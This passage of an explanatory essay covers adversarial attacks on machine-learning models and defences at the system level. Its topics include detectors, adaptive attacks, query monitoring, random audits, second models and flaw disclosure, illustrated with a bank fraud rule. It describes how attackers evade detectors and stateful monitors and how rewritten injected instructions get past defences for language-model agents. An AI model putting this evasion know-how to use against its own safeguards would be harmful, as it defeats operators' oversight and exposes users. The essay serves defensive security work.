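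The guarantee also excludes inputs that aren't close to the one tested, such as an unusual road scene or a legal Go position with a ring of stones. A certified label can still come with a misleading probability unless the developer also calculates limits on the model's confidence.

### Detecting attack inputs

A defender might try to detect attack inputs instead of classifying them correctly. The detector could be a second network trained to tell attacked images from ordinary ones, or a test for unusual activity inside the classifier. Either way, the attacker can search for an input that fools both the classifier and the detector.

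Florian Tramèr's 2022 paper *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* shows that detection is less of a shortcut than it seems. Suppose a system that can classify or reject inputs classifies an ordinary image x correctly, and for every change to x up to ε, it either rejects the altered image or still classifies it correctly. Then there also exists a classifier that never rejects and is robust to changes up to ε/2.

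In the proof, an attacker turns x into x′, at most ε/2 away. The new classifier searches within ε/2 of x′ for an input the system accepts, and returns the system's answer to it. The search always succeeds because x itself is within that distance. Any input it finds is within ε/2 of x′, and so within ε of x. Since the input is that close to x and the system accepted it, the system's answer must be correct.

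The search would take far too long to run for anyone to build a practical classifier this way, but the result is useful for checking claims about detectors. If a detector seems to catch every change up to 8/255, that implies a classifier that resists every change up to 4/255, and the developer should ask whether such a classifier is plausible given the best known ones. Tramèr applied this check to 13 published detectors, and the claims for 11 of them implied robustness far beyond what any classifier had achieved.

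The theorem doesn't show that careless attackers are hard to detect, and it doesn't apply to inputs that weren't made by altering an ordinary one, such as random noise. Detectors can do well on such inputs, as the extra "unfamiliar" class did on noise far from the training data, but they have little evidence to use when a thief submits an ordinary payment from an old account.

### Which failures each method covers

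| Method | Small changes | Edge cases | Biases | False confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Many, if similar to those in training | Mostly the kinds included in training | Only if the training attacks vary the biased feature | Partly; it reduced calibration error under attack but left it high |
| Provable repair | Within the listed regions | Those someone lists | Where someone can describe the affected inputs | Where the requirements limit the scores |
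| Certificates | All, up to the proved distance | No; a wrong answer can be certified | No, if the attacker can change the feature a lot | Only with a separate limit on confidence |
| Detectors | Often, until the attacker takes the detector into account | Inputs far from the data, but few odd combinations | Rarely, because the inputs look ordinary | Some, but attackers can also target the detector's score |

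Biases are hard to fix with adversarial training because the feature the attacker exploits often carries real information. To stop the thief with five cards, A(x) would have to include the same theft from an account of any age. Age would then no longer help the rule recognise thefts, and the retrained rule would probably set similar limits for every account, so honest customers with old accounts would lose their higher limits.

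### Testing with an attacker who adapts

An adaptive attack is designed or retrained against a particular defence. Without one, a tester can easily mistake resistance to an old attack for resistance to attacks in general. In May 2024, the retrained cyclic adversary won 3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, but the next adversary won 75%. The defence would have looked successful if the researchers had stopped after the first result.

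Some defences also make an attacker's search for bad inputs fail without removing those inputs. In gradient masking, the slope near an input becomes flat or misleading, so an attack that follows it gets stuck. Running the attack for longer can expose this. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports tests on image classifiers in which the number of attack steps rose from 10 to as many as 500. Two earlier defences, MART and UIAT, lost accuracy sharply, so stopping at 10 steps would have overstated their robustness. The paper's own method held up better.

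*AutoDojo* (2026) automates adaptive attacks on language-model agents by rewriting injected instructions in response to whatever defence is in place. A developer can train a detector on the rewritten attacks, which the paper describes as worthwhile, but the program then repeats its search against the new detector. Because attackers can always adapt after the defender does, a detector's score on past attacks is no longer a reliable measure once someone starts searching for new ones.

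Even an adaptive attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 published defences and got past all of them, although the developers had generally tried to test against adaptive attacks. Tseng and colleagues had the same problem when their attackers from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the KataGo versions they had trained to beat, which made those versions look robust. The ninth-round attacker, after longer training, beat all of those versions, even when they searched deeply.

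## Protecting a system whose learned rule can still fail

A thief who fools a bank's fraud rule still has to get the money out. The bank can hold large payments for a day, ask the customer to confirm them, or limit how much leaves an account each week, and all of these work even when the rule is wrong. A system can therefore be secure, meaning that attackers can't use it to do unacceptable harm, even if its learned rule isn't robust and attackers can reliably make it fail.

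### When a robust model is worth its cost

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue that most companies should improve the system around a model before paying for a robust one. Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, so a company that is rarely attacked may lose more from the extra mistakes than it saves.

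Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model handles attacks as well as any other input. The error rates are then

ordinary model: (1 − p) × (1 − A) + p

robust model: 1 − A + z

If all mistakes are equally harmful, the two models break even when the robust model's accuracy equals the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that aren't attacks. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, a loss of no more than 0.95 points. Real losses can be much larger. In the calibration tests by Obadinma and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy by about nine points, which would be worthwhile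 only if more than about 10% of inputs were attacks.

But mistakes rarely cost the same. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, the break-even loss of accuracy becomes

z = k × A × p / (1 − p + k × p)

With k = 10 and the other numbers unchanged, the robust model could be 8.7 points less accurate and still break even. Raff and colleagues accept that k can be very large. An honest borrower who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate.

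They therefore make exceptions for governments, for banks and for companies whose models go into other companies' products. The bank with the fraud rule is one exception. So was Cylance, because anyone could buy its antivirus product and study it at home. They also expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies fix their easier weaknesses.

### What an attack costs and earns

The share p also depends on the system, because thieves attack more often when attacks are profitable. Evtimov and colleagues recommend designing for a high work factor, a long-standing idea in computer security. The defender accepts that attacks are possible and tries to make them cost more than they earn.

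Suppose a thief wants to find a kind of payment that a larger fraud rule wrongly approves, under these invented conditions:

- The search takes 1,000 small test payments. The bank flags half of them, and each flagged test costs the thief a stolen card worth 20 dollars. The other tests cost 50 cents each in fees.
- Each theft after that uses up another 20-dollar card, succeeds 80% of the time and brings in 900 dollars.
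- The bank notices the pattern and stops it after 100 attempts.

The search costs 500 × 20 + 500 × 0.50 = 10,250 dollars. Each attempt then earns 0.8 × 900 − 20 = 700 dollars on average, so the thief makes 70,000 dollars from 100 attempts and keeps 59,750 after paying for the search. If the bank limits such payments to 100 dollars, the rule is just as easy to fool, but each attempt earns only 60 dollars on average and the thief loses 4,250 dollars overall.

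The assumption that the bank flags half the tests matches the rate *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) gives for existing attacks that see only a classifier's decisions. Attackers can lower that rate. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) redesigned such attacks and cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some of the new attacks needed only moderately more queries in total, but others needed far more.

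If the thief reduces the flagged tests to 100, those tests cost 2,000 dollars, and the attack is profitable even under the 100-dollar limit unless it takes more than 8,000 unflagged tests. The stealthiest methods would still lose money. According to *Rewriting the Budget*, they can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and a million would cost this thief 500,000 dollars.

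The deterrent is much weaker once someone has published the method. A thief who copies it doesn't have to pay for the search, and makes 6,000 dollars even with the limit in place. A loss also won't deter a saboteur or a hostile government that isn't seeking money.

### Whether attackers would rather break in

In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020), the security specialist Bruce Schneier argues that most attacks on machine learning systems will come through ordinary software flaws. Researchers have made a toy turtle that a classifier labels as a gun, but an intruder could get the same result, even with a perfectly robust model, by swapping the labels "turtle" and "gun" in the software. Schneier compares this with encryption, which attackers usually bypass instead of breaking the mathematics.

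Some evidence supports this view. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who computes gradients. Raff and colleagues examined eight well-known cases and found that criminals took money in only one. They also point out that an attacker usually has to break in to get full knowledge of a model, and by then has simpler options. Someone who can secretly alter a medical scan, for example, could probably alter the diagnosis in the patient's record instead.

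Attackers can exploit a learned rule without computing gradients. Spammers added harmless words to their messages, and people wore masks to fool ID.me's face recognition. Victims may not notice attacks that leave no sign of a break-in. Schneier says that submitting unusual inputs is much safer for the attacker than hacking a network, and may be easier to repeat on a large scale.

Most of this evidence also predates the decision models of 2026, which an attacker can mislead just by adding text to a document. The argument for breaking in is strongest when the attacker wants to steal or sabotage a model, and weak when the attacker wants one favourable decision from a service that accepts input from anyone.

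### Limits on what a decision can trigger

The 100-dollar limit works without recognising any attacks, but it assumes that small losses don't add up. A thief who can't send 900 dollars at once could send 100 dollars nine times, so the bank has to limit the total from each account as well as each payment. The thief could then spread the payments over more accounts, but would need another stolen card for each one.

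David C recommends similar limits for language models that can use tools, enforced by ordinary code outside the model. A simple version gives the model only the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is processing. While processing a stranger's email, an assistant can't open the user's private files, whatever instructions the email contains. This makes the assistant less useful, since it can't act on a stranger's legitimate request either. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

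Limits are also harder to set when a single decision can do serious harm. A car that steers into the oncoming lane can cause a collision that nobody can undo, whereas a bank can refund a payment.

### Evidence the attacker cannot write

Attacks are harder when the attacker has less control over the rule's input. Someone who can upload an image to a vision system can replace every pixel, but someone who has to fool a camera needs a projector or a printed patch. Evtimov and colleagues note that objects built to fool depth sensors are easier to notice and harder to make. They also found that physical attacks on video tend to work in some frames and fail in others, so sudden changes in a model's output can be a sign of an attack.

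In the one case of theft that Raff and colleagues examined, criminals stole photographs of people and animated them with deepfakes to pass a face-recognition check at a government tax office in China. They then sent invoices in those people's names and obtained $77 million. The check relied on a person's appearance, which anyone with a photograph could imitate. Raff and colleagues suggest registering people in person and having them sign invoices with a cryptographic key, which a criminal could still steal but couldn't make from a photograph.

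Attackers may be able to choose evidence that they can't change. For example, a thief can't change the age of an account but can pick an old one. The bank can get more information about a particular payment by asking the customer to confirm it in the bank's app, as long as the thief hasn't also taken over the customer's phone. Similarly, a company could check whether a leaked password is real by asking the service that issued it, instead of using a decision model to judge from the surrounding text.

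### Hidden scores and query monitoring

The bank can use exact probabilities for its own confidence gate while telling outsiders only whether a payment went through. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) say in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that a defender can easily counter attacks that rely on scores by shortening the probabilities or adding noise to them. But noise alone is a weaker defense than they suggest. If a service adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every reply, an attacker can reduce that standard deviation to 0.005 by averaging 100 replies to the same input.

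Hiding the scores altogether prevents this, but the attacker can still search using only the decisions. According to Lee and colleagues, that search takes up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, although a rule as simple as the bank's takes only about ten per account age. Hiding scores also works only if the attacker can't practise on a public copy or a similar model.

A long search gives the defender a chance to notice it. Query monitoring systems detect groups of similar inputs, then reject them or suspend the account. Early systems checked each account separately, so an attacker could evade them by spreading queries across several accounts. Later ones, such as Blacklight, compare each query with those from all accounts. But an attacker can learn from the rejections how different the queries need to be to get through. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet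 Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) built attacks that adapt in this way, raising the success rate against four monitoring systems from almost 0% to almost 100%.

Lee and colleagues add a second test to tell attacks from harmless series of similar images, such as frames from a security camera. In an attack, each query depends on the reply to the one before, which leaves a pattern in the model's scores over time. Their system also keeps part of its similarity check random and secret. It detected up to 100% of attack sequences, including those from Feng and colleagues' adaptive method, and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless ones, compared with 42% for an earlier system.

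A false-positive rate of 6% is high if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10,000 sequences of queries and ten of them are attacks. The monitor would catch all ten but also flag about 600 harmless sequences, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. The operator could slow down flagged users or ask them to verify their identity, but couldn't reasonably ban them all.

Monitoring also doesn't help against an attacker who already has a finished attack, such as a spammer with a list of good words that someone else compiled. Some searches are short, as they were against the decision models, so they leave little to detect.

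### Random audits of confident decisions

A confidence gate sends only uncertain cases to staff, so nobody looks at the confident mistakes. Raff and colleagues recommend picking decisions at random and carefully establishing the correct answer for each. This puts a statistical limit on how common successful attacks can be. If the bank audits n approved payments and finds no thefts, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

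3 / n

With 300 audits, the limit is 1%. If the bank approves 10,000 payments a day, as many as 100 of them could still be thefts. Lowering the limit to ten a day takes about 3,000 audits.

Audits can also end an attack sooner. In the worked example, the thief made 100 attempts, of which about 80 succeeded. If the bank audited 1.25% of approved payments, the first theft it audited would be, on average, the 80th. But it would have a 37% chance of auditing none of the 80, and even if it found one, staff would have to look for similar payments to discover the method.

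An audit needs a reliable way to check each decision it samples. Asking the customer can settle whether a payment was a theft, but it is harder to establish whether an automated judge scored an essay too high, because people may disagree about the right score. The sample must also be random, because if the bank never audits payments under 100 dollars, a thief who learns this can stay below that amount.

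### Second models and human reviewers

Another common precaution is to ask a second model. Suppose each of two models wrongly approves 10% of attacks, and an attack has to get past both. The share that succeeds is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed)

Suppose two models each miss 10% of attacks, and an attack gets through only if it fools both. If their failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks get through. If the second model misses half the attacks that fool the first, 5% get through. If both models miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through, and the second model adds nothing. A developer therefore can't find the combined failure rate by multiplying the two rates, and has to test the second model on the attacks that fooled the first.

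Models trained on similar data often fail in the same ways. Many attacks that work on one image classifier also work on others with different designs, several Go programs misevaluated the same ring-shaped groups, and the seven decision models shared some failures.

Even the 1% figure holds only for attacks that don't account for the second model. An attacker who knows about both can search for an input that fools both. If the models fail independently and the attacker gets no useful feedback, this would take 100 attempts on average instead of ten. It could take far fewer if the system's replies show which model rejected the input. Evtimov and colleagues recommend having models check each other because it makes attacks harder, but they left open how much harder it is to fool two models at once.

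When the models make independent mistakes, the bank also blocks more honest payments. If each model wrongly blocks 5% of honest payments and either one can block a payment, the bank blocks 9.75% of them. It would block only 5% if the models made the same mistakes. The bank could send payments to review when the models disagree, but that adds to the queue.

Likewise, a human reviewer who sees only the amount and the account's age is no better placed than the fraud rule to judge a case. Seeing that the rule was 98.2% confident may make things worse, because the reviewer may simply agree. A reviewer who phones the customer gets new evidence, and so is much less likely to share the rule's mistakes. But phone calls take time, so the bank also needs to stop attackers from flooding the review queue, for example by limiting how many cases one sender can add.

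### Reporting a flaw that has no clean fix

If an outsider finds an attack that gets past these measures, the people who rely on the model need to know. With ordinary software, the finder usually tells the vendor privately and publishes the flaw once a patch is ready. In *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) explain that this works badly for learned models because they are hard to patch. In one competition to make an image classifier resist attacks, the winning entry lowered accuracy from 79% to 62% and needed extra training on more than a billion images, and attacks still worked more than half the time. OpenAI once decided not to correct a known bug in its language model GPT-3 because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

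If a vendor can't or won't fix a flaw, its customers have to decide what risk to accept. Lohn and Hoffman therefore want reports of flaws to reach users as well as vendors, and to focus on reducing the harm. For example, a phone owner who hears about a flaw in face recognition can turn off face unlock without waiting for a new model.

They also want reports to include a working test. Security teams can often identify vulnerable software from its version number, but two customers may have adapted the same base model differently, so an attack may work on only one customer's version. Lohn and Hoffman thought sharing tests was fairly safe because attacks on learned models tended to be unreliable. That unreliability is less reassuring for attacks that use text. Text from a video game disguised most of the malware that Skylight Cyber tried, and anyone could have copied it. A vendor and its known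 customers might reasonably get such a test before the public does.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a fuller process with more detailed model documentation, automated checks of reported flaws and an independent panel to settle disputes. By 2026, practice still fell well short of this. Only three of the 12 reporting systems compared in *FLARE-AI* accepted anonymous reports. Most asked for the name of the model but not its version or how the reporter had accessed it, although developers need those details to reproduce a flaw. There was little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

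The paper also introduces a tool that produces one machine-readable report, which the person who found the flaw can send to several developers, agencies and databases. Only six fields are required. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, these reports can now go into the system that the CERT Coordination Center uses for software flaws. The center's staff can alert other affected companies and issue CVE identifiers.

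The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) do not exclude flaws in models. Under these rules, the organisations that assign CVE identifiers must not decide solely on whether a product uses machine learning, and they should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists. This is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's view that identifiers are for separate, fixable weaknesses.

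But the rules also advise against counting a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection method as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. That could exclude many attacks on spam filters and malware detectors. The bank's fraud rule probably wouldn't qualify anyway, because identifiers are meant for publicly available products. The bank would need its own list of known failures.

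A flaw with a CVE identifier is also less certain to be fully analysed than it once was. In April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave up its goal of fully analysing every CVE entry and began to prioritise the most dangerous, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026). Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wants AI companies to take a larger part in the CVE programme. Their involvement might bring in more people who can assess flaws in models.

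### Why tests must be repeated after every update

A record of a model's flaws goes out of date when the model changes. The newer version of the decision model JEV resisted 107 attacks that had worked on the old version, but failed against 57 that the old version had resisted. A company that retested only for the known failures would have missed the new ones.

Raff and colleagues recommend regular retraining partly because it stops an attacker's saved inputs from working. It has the same effect on the defender's saved tests. If an old attack fails on a new model, the weakness may be gone, or the attacker may only need to adjust the input slightly, as happened with the retrained KataGo. The tester therefore has to rerun the saved attacks and also search for new ones, with at least as much effort as before.

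If an attack succeeds on 20 of 100 cases before an update and on 12 of 100 afterwards, the drop could easily be due to chance. The tester should therefore also repeat the search on the unchanged model.

The tests have to cover the whole system, because other parts may depend on how the old model behaved. If a new version generally gives higher probabilities, a threshold of 0.85 will let more decisions through without review. Evtimov and colleagues found that some systems had to keep old models running beside new ones because other code relied on the old outputs, and that known weaknesses often stayed in use for a long time as a result. In such cases, they suggest leaving the main model unchanged and updating separate checks around it, which is faster. Those checks need the same tests after each change, and attackers can also look for edge cases in any that are learned models.
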